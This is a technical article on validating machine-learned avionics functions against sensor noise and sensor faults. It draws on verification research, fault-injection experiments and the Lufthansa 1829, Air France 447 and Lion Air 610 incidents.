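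The noise measurements are probably more useful than the verdict. A test based on bench noise alone would have understated the random noise in the aircraft by a factor of about 100. Even the "flight" noise may not represent flight well, because the team mainly chose recordings made during taxiing, especially while the aircraft waited for clearance.

Twenty readings a second can represent vibration only up to 10 hertz. Faster vibration appears at a false, lower frequency unless a filter removes it before sampling. A propeller at 1,300 revolutions per minute turns about 21.7 times a second, and its vibration would appear at about 1.7 hertz. The peak between 1 and 2 hertz may therefore not show the vibration's true frequency.

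#### Noise in pictures of birds

In *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026) trained networks to identify bird species in camera pictures, as part of a system to prevent bird strikes near airports. They used separate classifiers for large, medium and small birds. To simulate sensor noise, they added an independent Gaussian random number to each pixel value in the test pictures, with standard deviations up to 0.40. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

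| Classifier | Test pictures | Accuracy without added noise | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large birds | 252 | 97.62% | 94.44% | 59.13% |
| Medium birds | 240 | 96.25% | 95.00% | 59.58% |
| Small birds | 140 | 92.86% | 88.57% | 60.71% |

At 0.05 the classifiers lost eight, three and six correct answers respectively, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but the figures for 0.40 in the last column may be wrong. All three are identical to the accuracies the paper reports for its heaviest simulated rain, which suggests they may have been copied from that test by mistake.

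The small loss at 0.05 is consistent with how random noise behaves. Each picture has 786,432 inputs (512 × 512 pixels in three colours), so many independent errors can cancel out.

#### What added pixel noise leaves out

Real camera noise differs from independent Gaussian noise in several ways that reduce this cancellation. Light arrives as separate photons, and the count fluctuates by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons typically varies by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by 10, or 10%. The noise therefore differs between bright and dark parts of a picture, and raising the camera's gain at dusk amplifies it.

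Some errors stay the same from frame to frame. Each pixel has its own offset, and the current it produces without light increases with temperature. Rows or columns can share an error from the electronics that read them.

Image processing further correlates the errors in different pixels. Most colour cameras measure one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads an error across the picture and between colour channels. Compression can add blocky patterns. Shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of four by four pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter, but reduces errors that cover the whole block much less. Adding fresh noise to the shrunken picture would miss this difference.

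Unlike pixel noise, vibration blurs the image, and it can bend straight edges in a camera that reads its rows one after another. A runway detector might tolerate strong pixel noise and still misplace a corner when the runway edge bends by two pixels.

#### A small change through the whole landing system

An error of a few pixels matters only through its effect on the aircraft's estimated position. Suppose a runway is 45 metres wide and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. From 3 kilometres away, the runway is 30 pixels wide in the image, and a one-pixel error in that width changes the calculated distance by about 100 metres. From 1 kilometre away, it is 90 pixels wide, and the same error changes the distance by about 11 metres.

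Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a full chain for Airbus in which a network finds the runway corners and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the position. Over 1,000 unaltered images, the solver's median error was about 70 metres with exact corners and about 201 metres with the network's own corners.

They then rotated 100 images, as if the aircraft were rolling, and changed their contrast. The experiment is relevant, although neither change is a form of sensor noise, because it measured the final position error and compared three ways of searching for the worst case. Random search tried random values within the permitted ranges. Gradient search repeatedly calculated which small change would increase the position error fastest. GeoRobust divided the ranges into boxes, tested them and subdivided the most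 promising ones.

Gradient search did no better than random search when only rotation varied, and worse when contrast varied too. With rotation of up to 10° either way and moderate changes in contrast, the median error it produced levelled off at around 500 metres. GeoRobust took the error past the experiment's failure limit of 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. A model that withstands gradient search, a standard method for finding harmful inputs, may therefore still be fragile.

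GeoRobust made at least 90% of the images fail with rotations of around 15° at distances under 2,600 metres, but needed about 30° at longer distances. Based on the geometry of runway width, we would expect the closer images to need larger rotations, so the network probably caused many of the close-range failures. A missed runway counted as an error of 5,000 metres.

The failure limit is extremely loose for a landing, so an image that passes may still give an unusable position. Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust narrowed the search area by more than 80% in ten iterations. It is a good search for failures, but it does not prove that the discarded regions are "mathematically safe", as they describe them. The method ranks boxes from sampled points, and it is guaranteed to find the worst case only as the number of iterations approaches infinity. The guarantee also requires the error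 to vary without jumps, but the error can jump when the network switches to a different candidate runway.

### Random tests, statistical bounds and formal proof

Random testing is the easiest method to apply to a complete system. It doesn't need new labels, because testers can compare the output with and without noise. AVSI describes a similar test for self-driving cars, in which software adds bad weather to a picture and checks that the steering angle stays about the same.

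If N independent random trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/N. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand failure-free trials, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion. The bound applies only to the kind of noise used in the trials. Thousands of consecutive frames from one approach do not count as thousands of independent trials, because they share the same runway, light and camera.

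A formal proof covers every disturbance in a region, including those too rare for random testing to find. The simplest method calculates a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. One neuron calculates 2x − 1, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Another passes on x unchanged, and the output is the first value minus the second. The method treats the two ranges as unrelated, so it gives an output range of −0.3 to 0.3, even though the output is x − 1 and always lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

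The range is correct but too wide, so a verifier using it might fail to prove a true property. Splitting the input at 1.0 and treating each half separately narrows the output range to −0.2 to 0.2. Tracking how both neurons depend on x gives the exact range. Modern tools combine these two improvements. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

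The computation needed for a proof can grow very quickly with the size of the network. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), an early proof tool called Reluplex worked on small networks for collision avoidance, but the computation it needs grows exponentially, which limits it in practice to small regions of the input space. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical alternative, calls proof intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. This is too pessimistic as a general limit. The 2026 competition included a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image network with millions of neurons, although its inclusion does not mean that the tools solve every case. The difficulty also depends on the size of the disturbance and the property to prove.

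For runway images, proofs still require large simplifications. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) describes a runway classifier whose developers shrank its images to 32 × 32 pixels so that current proof tools could handle them. The classifier only decides whether a runway is present, and its data leave out runways that cover between 1 and 25 pixels. A proof about it provides little evidence about whether a full-size network can locate a runway's corners.

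Proof is much more practical for networks with only a few numerical inputs. Cofer suggests formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense testing for such networks. Dense testing can amount to a proof if a Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change between tested points. For example, an airspeed network might have one pressure input and a Lipschitz constant K of 0.02 metres per second per pascal. If testers check it every 10 pascals, no input is more than 5 pascals from a tested one, so its output can differ from the nearest tested output by at most 0.1 metres per second.

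Proof tools can also find faults that developers did not expect. Cofer reports an analysis showing that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned its aircraft away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn it away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Even a correct proof may not exactly describe the code in the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues point out that many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. When a result is close to the limit set by a property, calculating in a different order can change whether the property holds. Developers need to analyse the rounding on the target hardware or prove the property with some margin.

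EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two partners, found that most properties that can be proved are local, which means they hold around particular inputs. It recommends combining methods, which seems right. For a small airspeed network, a proof over the whole range of pressures may be possible. For a full-size camera network, most of the evidence about noise will have to come from random tests with realistic noise, supported by searches for bad cases and a few local proofs.

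### What validation should cover

The noise used in tests should come from the sensor as installed in the aircraft. Engineers need recordings from several aircraft, with the engines running and in every relevant phase of flight. They should measure the noise's correlation over time and between channels, as well as its standard deviation. They can then run the model with the recorded noise and with independent Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. If the model's errors differ much between the two runs, the Gaussian tests are not good enough.

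Vibration recordings need a sampling rate high enough for the engine and propeller, or a filter that prevents false low frequencies. Temperature tests should cover the sensor's permitted range and realistic rates of change. In one of the Smart-ADAHRS simulations, the accelerometers warmed by 2 °C a second for 100 seconds and had about 100 times their normal sensitivity to temperature. The angle error reached 5°. That is a useful stress test, but an accelerometer that warms by 200 °C is no guide to normal operation. (Bias and drift beyond the specification are sensor faults and need their own tests.)

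Testers should add noise at the point where it arises, then run the rest of the processing chain. For a camera, this means adding it before colour processing, compression and downscaling. The acceptance limit should apply to the quantity the aircraft uses, such as its position relative to the runway.

If an autopilot uses the model's output, validation also has to include the autopilot's response. Suppose a landing system estimates height ten times a second, with an independent error of 1 metre in each estimate. Calculating vertical speed from two successive heights gives an error of about 14 metres per second. A filter can reduce this error, but it delays the response to a real descent. Errors that change slowly barely disturb the calculated speed, but the autopilot may follow them and steer the aircraft off its path. Tests on separate frames would miss both problems.

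#### Choosing ε

Each input needs its own ε, in its own units, based on the sensor's specification and measurements in the aircraft. Setting ε as a percentage of the reading is convenient but can be badly wrong. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives an example of a stability property in which the output must stay within set limits when the input varies by 5%. Applying 5% to each input of the airspeed network would allow an error of about 5,000 pascals in static pressure at sea level, equivalent to more than 400 metres of altitude, but no error in a pitch angle of zero.

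Individual readings can also exceed the typical noise given in the specification. If a camera delivers 10,000 pixel values 30 times a second, with independent Gaussian noise, the noise in at least one pixel will exceed an ε of five standard deviations about every six seconds, and an ε of six about every 28 minutes. A proof that covers nearly all the noise therefore needs a large ε, and it must also cover the case in which thousands of pixels reach their limits in the most harmful combination. Independent noise would practically never do this, so a model can work well even if the proof fails.

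If a robustness proof fails, developers can prove robustness to a smaller set of disturbances that the sensor can produce, for example by limiting the total size of the noise as well as the change to each pixel. They should then estimate how often real noise falls outside that set and include those cases in the system's failure rate. Shrinking ε until the proof succeeds would be a mistake. If no proof is feasible, a statistical bound from recorded noise is better evidence than a proof for an ε smaller than the sensor's normal noise.

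## What does a failing sensor feed to a model?

A sensor that fails in flight can keep producing numbers that look legitimate, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust*. A model will process those numbers like any others.

### The main faults and their causes

In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues at NASA and the actuator manufacturer Moog define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in a sensor's output when nothing is wrong with the system it measures. They give an equation for each main type of fault. In the versions below, x is the reading, x₀ is the correct value and n is ordinary noise.

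| Fault | Reading | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x = x₀ + b + n | Wrong calibration |
| Drift | x = x₀ + b(t) + n | Long exposure of a platinum thermometer to heat, which can shift it by several degrees a year |
| Scaling error | x = a·x₀ + n | A crack in the sensing element of a pressure sensor or accelerometer |
| Excess noise | x = x₀ + n + extra noise | A stray magnetic field near a magnetic position sensor |
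| Freezing | x = c | Ice that jams a moving vane |
| Dropout | x = 0, or no value | A lost contact between the sensing element and its wires |

Balaban and colleagues model the noise fault as noise alone, with no signal. The table follows Adams and colleagues, who add extra noise to the signal. Any of these faults can come and go, which makes it harder to diagnose.

A bias and a scaling error can have the same effect at one speed but very different effects at another. At 70 metres per second near sea level, the pressure difference is about 3,000 pascals, so a bias of 300 pascals and a scaling error of 10% both raise the calculated airspeed to about 73. At 30 metres per second, the scaling error raises it to 31.5, but the bias raises it to 37. A test at cruising speed would therefore greatly understate the effect of the bias on an aircraft slowing down to land.

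Drift is hard to notice because it adds so little error from one reading to the next. If a pressure sensor drifts by 1 pascal a minute and its noise is typically 15 pascals, the noise hides each step, but after five hours the error is 300 pascals. Preprocessing can also make one fault look like another. If the software fills gaps with the last good reading, a dropout looks like a frozen sensor to the model.

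Recordings of real faults are scarce, and Balaban and colleagues add that it is difficult to cause a particular fault on purpose. For *UAV-SEAD*, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) collected 1,396 flight logs from small drones, covering over 52 hours of flying with no artificial faults. They warn that finding a single natural anomaly may take hundreds of flights. Their anomalies are errors in the drone's estimated position, speed or orientation, which can come from the software or the surroundings as well as from a sensor. The logs are therefore more useful for studying how anomalies begin in real flights than for measuring the effect of one known fault.

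### Camera faults

Dirt on a lens blocks some of the light and scatters light from elsewhere into the picture. This causes a scaling error and a bias, usually in only part of the image. Unlike dirt, a water drop bends the light and can shift part of the runway's edge in the image, which correcting the brightness will not fix.

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. In the earlier example, a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels is 3 kilometres from a runway 45 metres wide. If the aircraft yaws at 10° a second during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the image smears sideways by about 3.5 pixels. A network that treats the outer limits of the smear as the runway's edges would measure a width of 33.5 pixels instead of 30, making the aircraft appear about 310 metres closer than it is.

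A pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can record. In an ordinary picture with brightness levels from 0 to 255, wet tarmac in low sun and the white paint on it may both be recorded as 255, and no later processing can separate them. The remedy would have to be in the camera, either by raising the exposure limit or by adding a second, darker exposure.

A dead pixel is stuck at one value. If it reads 0 where it should read 160, and preprocessing averages blocks of four by four pixels, the block comes out 10 levels too dark. That is probably harmless, though a whole dead row might look like a line on the ground. A frozen frame is much more dangerous. At 70 metres per second, a picture two seconds old places the aircraft 140 metres behind its real position, though the picture can be perfectly sharp.

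### A blocked pitot tube

An airspeed indicator calculates speed from the difference between total pressure, from the pitot tube, and static pressure, using a fixed sea-level air density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. Suppose an aircraft is at 5,000 feet in a standard atmosphere with an indicated speed of 150 knots (77 metres per second). The static pressure is about 84,310 pascals and the difference is about 3,650 pascals, so the total pressure is about 87,950 pascals.

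Ice now seals both the front of the tube and its drain hole, trapping the air inside. While the aircraft stays level, the indicator stays at 150 knots even if the aircraft speeds up or slows down. When it climbs to 6,000 feet, the static pressure falls to about 81,200 pascals but the trapped pressure stays the same:

87,950 − 81,200 = 6,750 pascals

V = √(2 × 6,750 / 1.225) ≈ 105 metres per second, or 204 knots

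The indicated airspeed has risen by 54 knots, whatever the aircraft's actual speed. (A formula that allows for the compression of the air gives a reading of about 202 knots.) In a descent to 4,000 feet, the reading would fall to about 52 knots, because it now varies with altitude instead of airspeed.

An autopilot can make this error worse. One that holds airspeed by raising or lowering the nose would respond to an indicated 204 knots by pulling up. The aircraft would climb and slow down while the indicated speed rose further, and the autopilot would pull up again.

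Each number in this example is plausible on its own, since aircraft often fly at 204 knots and 6,000 feet and both pressures are within their normal ranges. The error shows when the airspeed is compared with other measurements. Going from 150 to 204 knots at the same angle of attack should increase lift by a factor of about 1.85. If the aircraft is really still at 150 knots, its angle of attack has barely changed and the accelerometers still read about 1 g, instead of the 1.85 g or so that 204 knots would produce.

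If ice blocks the front of the tube but the drain hole stays open, the pressure inside can instead fall towards static pressure, and the indicated speed then drops towards zero. "Blocked pitot tube" is therefore too vague to describe what a model will receive. Holding the airspeed reading at 150 knots in a simulation would produce a third pattern, which would match the trapped-pressure case only in level flight.

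The invented airspeed network has enough other inputs to detect the conflict, but whether it uses them depends on its training. Suppose a simple linear model combines two independent estimates of airspeed, one from the pressures with a typical error of 0.5 metres per second and one from the other inputs with a typical error of 5. If it is trained on healthy sensors to minimise the average squared error, it will weight each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. The pressures then get 99% of the weight, so the model would pass on more than 53 of the 54 knots of error.

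### Voting among redundant sensors

Aircraft usually carry more than one of each important sensor. With two, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell from the readings alone which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the middle value. If three airspeed readings are 150, 151 and 204 knots, it uses 151 and can reject 204 as faulty. But if two of the sensors' tubes have the same blockage, the readings might be 150, 203 and 204. The computer then uses 203 and may reject the 150 reading, which is the only correct one.

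Designers rely on two such failures rarely happening together, which is true if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that some pair fails in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. If a shared cause disables all three once for every hundred failures of a single sensor, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, more than 300 times as high. The redundancy is still worthwhile, but the shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

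Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*, list several such causes. Ice can block several probes, and lightning can melt them. Damage to the aircraft's nose can disturb the airflow around sensors on both sides, and maintenance staff can forget to remove the pitot tube covers. The review, partly from Airbus, adds that there may be other, unidentified causes.

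Voting can also miss a single fault for a long time. Raab and Fezans explain in *Measuring the Angle of Attack* that a sensor that freezes in steady cruise keeps agreeing with the others because the correct value is hardly changing. The disagreement appears only when the aircraft manoeuvres, and if a second sensor has frozen by then, the two frozen sensors may outvote the third.

The alternative is to compare different kinds of measurement. Raab and Fezans, of the German Aerospace Center, did this for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. They calculated it separately from motion sensors inside the aircraft and from a model of the lift, then compared the results with the reading from the vane on the outside. The vane and the motion sensors share few causes of failure, but they measure slightly different things. The motion sensors do not detect wind, so at a flight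 speed of 70 metres per second, a vertical gust of 5 metres per second makes a difference of about 4°. In one abrupt manoeuvre on an Airbus A320, rotation alone made the angle at the vane differ by about 1° from the angle at the middle of the aircraft.

The lift model avoids some of the problems wind causes, but it needs the pitot pressure, so a blocked tube would make the calculated angle wrong and a healthy vane look faulty. A conflict between measurements therefore doesn't necessarily show what is wrong. Raab and Fezans used recordings from healthy sensors, mainly to find out when such checks would raise false alarms, so their data cannot show how many real faults the checks would catch.

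Lopes and colleagues reviewed more than 40 papers, 80% of which use other measurements to estimate the quantity that a suspect sensor measures. The estimate can both expose a faulty reading and replace it. Most of the papers use physical equations, although methods that learn from data have become popular since about 2018.

#### Where should a learned function connect?

If a model receives only the voted value from three sensors, and two of them are frozen but agree, the model gets one normal-looking reading and no information from the third sensor. Giving the model all three readings keeps that information, but the model still has to learn to use it.

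A network trained only on data from healthy sensors is unlikely to learn to discount a sensor that disagrees with the other two. The three inputs are almost identical in that data, so the network can fit the examples about equally well however it divides the weight among them. It might rely entirely on the left sensor, and tests with healthy sensors would hardly reveal this. Even if it weights the three equally, one reading that is 54 knots too high moves the answer by 18 knots, whereas a middle-value vote would hardly move at all. For a single fault, the older voting method is better unless the developers train the network on disagreements.

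### What happened in real aircraft

The systems in the incidents below used conventional software, not learned models. The incidents show what failing sensors send to a computer. A learned model connected to the same sensors would have received the same data, but the incidents cannot show how it would have responded.

#### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors agreed

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in rain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's accident investigators, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position at roughly 4.5° about eight minutes into the flight, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C. The third kept working.

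For several minutes nothing happened, because 4.5° was below the limit set by the aircraft's stall protection. That limit falls as the Mach number rises, and it was down to 4.2° by the time the co-pilot switched off the autopilot near 31,000 feet. The protection activated at once and pushed the nose down, even though the co-pilot was pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet.

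The flight control computers had been using only sensors 1 and 2, as they normally did unless their monitoring rejected one. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers rejected sensor 3 because it differed too much from the other two. The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. Technicians on the ground suspected from the three values that two sensors were frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the problem began, the crew solved it by switching off one of the air data units concerned.

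The frozen sensor reading became dangerous because another input changed. The system would have passed a two-minute test with the sensor frozen and the speed held constant.

The BFU found no contamination, damage or defect in the sensors that would explain the freeze. Within five weeks, regulators required an emergency procedure for crews. A later U.S. rule also required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on this family of aircraft.

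Two vanes had jammed at the same time on this aircraft family before. AINonline's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports the findings on an A320 that crashed off Perpignan in November 2008. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors properly, and water inside two of them froze in flight. The crew were busy with an improvised series of checks and did not notice that the sensors had jammed.

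#### Air France 447: the readings disagreed

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flew into ice crystals at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The crystals obstructed all three pitot probes at slightly different times, so the measured speeds fell up to a few seconds apart and disagreed. The computers rejected the readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without protection against stalling.

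The comparison did detect the fault, and control passed to the crew. The aircraft was still flyable, and the co-pilot's probe had cleared for good within 43 seconds, but the crew pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. Detecting a fault and handing over control is safe only if whoever takes over can cope, and the same would apply to a monitor for a learned function.

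The pitot fault also spread into other numbers. In an example calculated for the same type of aircraft at 35,000 feet, icing reduces the Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3:

| Quantity | Correct value | Value with iced probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
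| Wind | 30 knots headwind | 249 knots tailwind |

The computers use Mach number to correct the static pressure and the temperature, so one bad pressure reading changes the Mach number, airspeed, altitude, temperature and wind. A model that takes the last four as inputs would not be getting four independent pieces of evidence. The inputs might even appear to confirm each other, because the wrong wind accounts for the difference between the wrong airspeed and the correct ground speed. A tailwind of 249 knots is a strong sign of a fault, but it helps only if the system checks for implausible winds.

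The stall warning's threshold depends on Mach number. When all three Mach values were too low, the threshold probably jumped to about 10°, which silenced the warning although the angle-of-attack sensors were working. Later, deep in the stall, the measured speeds were so low that the computers classed the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped again. The designers had assumed that below 60 knots there would be too little airflow for a reliable measurement. Rejecting an input outside the expected range is not always safe, because the aircraft may really be flying outside that range.

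#### Lion Air 610: one sensor with a bias

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° higher than the right one. MCAS, a function that lowers the nose when the angle of attack is too high, used only one sensor at a time, and on that flight it used the left one. It pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

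Maintenance had fitted the sensor the day before to replace one with a break in its wiring that opened and closed with temperature. The computers had detected this fault and removed the speed and altitude from the captain's display. The new sensor sent a steady signal with a large bias, but the aircraft could not detect the fault because the signal looked valid.

The bias also affected airspeed and altitude, which the computers correct for angle of attack. The captain's and first officer's airspeeds differed by about 15 knots, less than the 20-knot threshold for unreliable airspeed in the crew's checklist. The aircraft should have displayed a warning when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10° for 10 seconds, but a software error had tied that warning to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

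KNKT calculated a rate of about one angle-of-attack sensor failure per million sensor hours on the 737 MAX, compared with a permitted rate of one in 10 million for a hazardous failure. That calculation is weak evidence because it rests on a single failure. KNKT also cites 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around take-off, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, roughly the permitted rate. Either rate is a reason not to let any function, learned or not, depend on a single vane.

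Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that Boeing's redesigned system checks whether each vane behaves as expected, for instance whether it moves as the nose rises at take-off. A vane with a constant bias could pass the take-off check because it still moves, so the comparison between the two sides is still necessary.

### Experiments with learned models

#### Faulty data from a hydraulic rig

Adams and colleagues studied a public set of 2,205 recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. They trained models to recognise four kinds of wear, such as a leaking pump or a slow valve, from the mean and variance of each sensor's signal. They used decision trees, which sort a recording through a series of thresholds, and random forests, which in this study combined the answers of 100 trees.

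They added either a constant offset or random noise to the training data and tested the models on clean data, so the experiment covers a sensor that was faulty during development rather than one that fails in service.

The effect of a failing sensor depended heavily on the model's inputs. An offset b changes a signal's mean by b but not its variance, while independent noise with variance τ² raises the variance by τ² and leaves the mean roughly unchanged. In the experiments, offsets quickly degraded models that used means and had no effect on models that used variances. Noise degraded the variance models almost immediately, but models that used means generally performed well until it affected more than 10 sensors. Models that used both degraded more slowly, and forests did better than single trees.

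A fault in just one sensor generally made no difference to the published accuracy, even with an offset of twice the sensor's normal range. But that accuracy is an average over all 17 choices of faulty sensor, so a large drop for one sensor could go unnoticed. If a fault in one important sensor lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points and faults in the others had no effect, the average would fall by only one point. The rig also has six pressure sensors and four thermometers, so the models could often get the same information from another sensor.

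Using variances in place of pressure readings would not suit the airspeed network. Airspeed depends on the pressure level, and variance removes that level along with any constant offset. Variance might still be useful as an extra input, since it drops to zero when a sensor freezes.

#### A robot that loses its cameras

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) tests sensor failure more directly, by removing sensors while the model is working. It simulated a robot with two cameras and a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. The robot moves on a flat surface and does not fly. It had 12 seconds to reach a goal in a 14-by-14-metre arena with 20 obstacles. The experiment replaced the picture from a disabled camera with zeros and ran each combination 500 times.

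FLYNN is a network wired like a fruit fly's brain, and SmallWorld is a similar network with artificial wiring. EfficientNet and MobileNet are built around standard image networks. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of successful runs with the lidar on, and the second is the percentage with it off.

| Cameras | FLYNN with lidar | SmallWorld | EfficientNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
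| Both on | 96.6 / 83.8 | 88.8 / 71.4 | 85.2 / 84.2 | 86.6 / 83.8 |
| Left off | 73.4 / 55.0 | 71.0 / 37.4 | 59.2 / 55.2 | 85.4 / 74.8 |
| Right off | 91.6 / 74.4 | 62.4 / 59.8 | 66.0 / 57.6 | 62.6 / 55.4 |
| Both off | 64.6 / 45.2 | 53.0 / 36.2 | 44.6 / 36.0 | 56.6 / 41.2 |

A version of FLYNN that never had a lidar succeeded in 95.2% of runs with both cameras. The version with lidar, which had trained with it always on, succeeded in only 83.8% when the lidar was off, although it had the same working cameras. Adding the lidar slightly improved FLYNN's best performance but made it much more vulnerable to losing that sensor, as expected from the weighting argument for the airspeed network. Differences in training between the two versions may explain part of the gap.

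Zero means free space in the lidar input, so if a disabled lidar also sends zeros, as the disabled cameras did, the network receives the same input as in an empty arena. This may have added to the collisions, which rose from 2.3 to 19.3 per run when the lidar was off.

MobileNet dropped about 1 percentage point when it lost the left camera and 24 when it lost the right. FLYNN with lidar did worse without the left camera than without the right. Nothing in the task favours one side, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi could not identify the cause. They trained each model only once, so another training run might reverse the pattern. A test that disables only the left sensor would not be enough for an aircraft with sensors on both sides.

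EfficientNet and MobileNet were trained with missing sensors, while the other two networks were not. They still did worse than FLYNN with lidar when both cameras were off and the lidar was on. This doesn't show that such training is useless, because the networks differ in many other ways and the experiment didn't compare versions of the same network trained with and without missing sensors.

Brief losses did less harm. When both cameras cut out for half of every four-second cycle, FLYNN with lidar still succeeded in 89.6% of runs. Like the other models, it has an internal memory of earlier inputs, which may help compensate for brief gaps. That memory could also retain a wrong value after a fault has cleared, but the experiment did not test wrong values.

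#### How far the results apply to aircraft

The robot experiment tested only complete sensor dropouts, and its simulated lidar had no noise or delay. A black picture is easy to recognise, but a frozen frame, a wet lens or two biased vanes that agree could make a model's output just as wrong and be much harder to detect.

The robot could survive mistakes that an aircraft could not. With no cameras and no lidar, MobileNet still reached the goal in 41% of runs, but collided about 220 times per run. It still received the direction of the goal and a signal when it touched something, so it could bump its way around the obstacles. For a landing aircraft, success would have to include a limit on the error at every moment.

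The failure rates are also far higher than those in aviation. The best success rate without cameras was 64.6%, so the robot failed in more than a third of runs. Even if a model had succeeded in all 500 runs, that would only support a claim that its failure rate was below about 0.6% for that one fault in that one arena.

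## How should the response to failing sensors be tested?

A tester can compare the airspeed network's output with the true airspeed when every sensor works, but if ice blocks a pitot tube, the right result depends on how the designers want the system to respond. The system can tolerate the fault and accept a less accurate output, detect the fault and exclude the sensor, replace the reading with an estimate from other measurements, or disengage and leave the job to another function or the crew.

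Tolerating a fault is acceptable if the output error stays within its limit for as long as the fault lasts. If the system excludes a sensor, it has to do so quickly and choose the right one. On Lufthansa 1829, the computers rejected the only working angle-of-attack vane. If the system replaces a failed sensor's reading with an estimate, the error can grow over time. For example, if software updates the last good airspeed using an accelerometer that reads 0.02 m/s² too high, the estimate is wrong by 1.2 m/s after one minute and 12 m/s after ten, even in steady wind. Disengagement should be tested with pilots in a simulator to check that they can cope.

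### Training on injected faults

Fault injection means adding a modelled fault to recorded or simulated data. Real faults are rare, so developers may train the model on injected faults as well as test it with them, but this training can make the model perform worse in normal flight.

The simple linear model from the blocked-tube example shows why. It gave the pressures 99% of the weight because the airspeed estimate based on them had a typical error of 0.5 metres per second, compared with 5 for its other estimate. If developers make the pressure-based airspeed 54 knots too high or too low in a tenth of the training examples, the best weight for it falls to about 24%. A tube failure that causes a 54-knot error in the pressure-based airspeed then shifts the model's estimate by only 13 knots, but the model's typical error with healthy sensors rises from 0.5 to 3.8 metres per second.

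A neural network can do better because its weighting can depend on the inputs. It might rely on the pressures until the two estimates differ by more than 20 metres per second, and then ignore them. This barely reduces accuracy in normal flight, but most faults smaller than 20 metres per second go undetected. With healthy sensors, the difference will also exceed the threshold in about 7 of every 100,000 comparisons if the errors are Gaussian and independent. At ten comparisons a second, that is two or three false rejections an hour. Requiring several large differences in a row prevents most of these but delays the response to real faults, and it doesn't prevent false rejections during a gust that lasts for several seconds.

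Injecting faults into the training data also makes faults look more common than they are. Suppose a strong gust causes a large disagreement on one flight in 1,000 and a sensor fault causes one on one flight in 100,000. Faults then cause only about 1% of large disagreements. If a tenth of the training flights contain an injected fault, faults cause about 99% of the large disagreements in the training data, and the network may learn to discard a correct airspeed in a gust.

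Lopes and colleagues also note in their review of air data monitoring that nobody can guarantee that inserted faults resemble real ones. Two of the systems they reviewed learned to recognise five types of fault, which someone had to list in advance. Lopes and colleagues prefer to train a system on fault-free flights and have it flag departures from normal. This could catch unforeseen faults, but it could also flag unforeseen weather.

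A fair test of a network trained on injected faults would use types of fault that were left out of training, for instance by training on biases and freezes and testing on drifts. It would also compare the network's performance on normal flights with that of an otherwise identical network trained without faults.

### NADIR and failures that agree

The New Air Data Monitoring project (NADIR) addresses sensor failures that voting does not detect. EASA manages it, the European Union funds it, and Airbus leads it with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* gives a budget of €760,000 and describes the target as consistent, possibly simultaneous failures of several air data sensors. The new methods may use physical equations, learn from data or combine the two. They must not make the normal flight control laws less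 available than they are today, which rules out a monitor that disengages whenever its result is uncertain.

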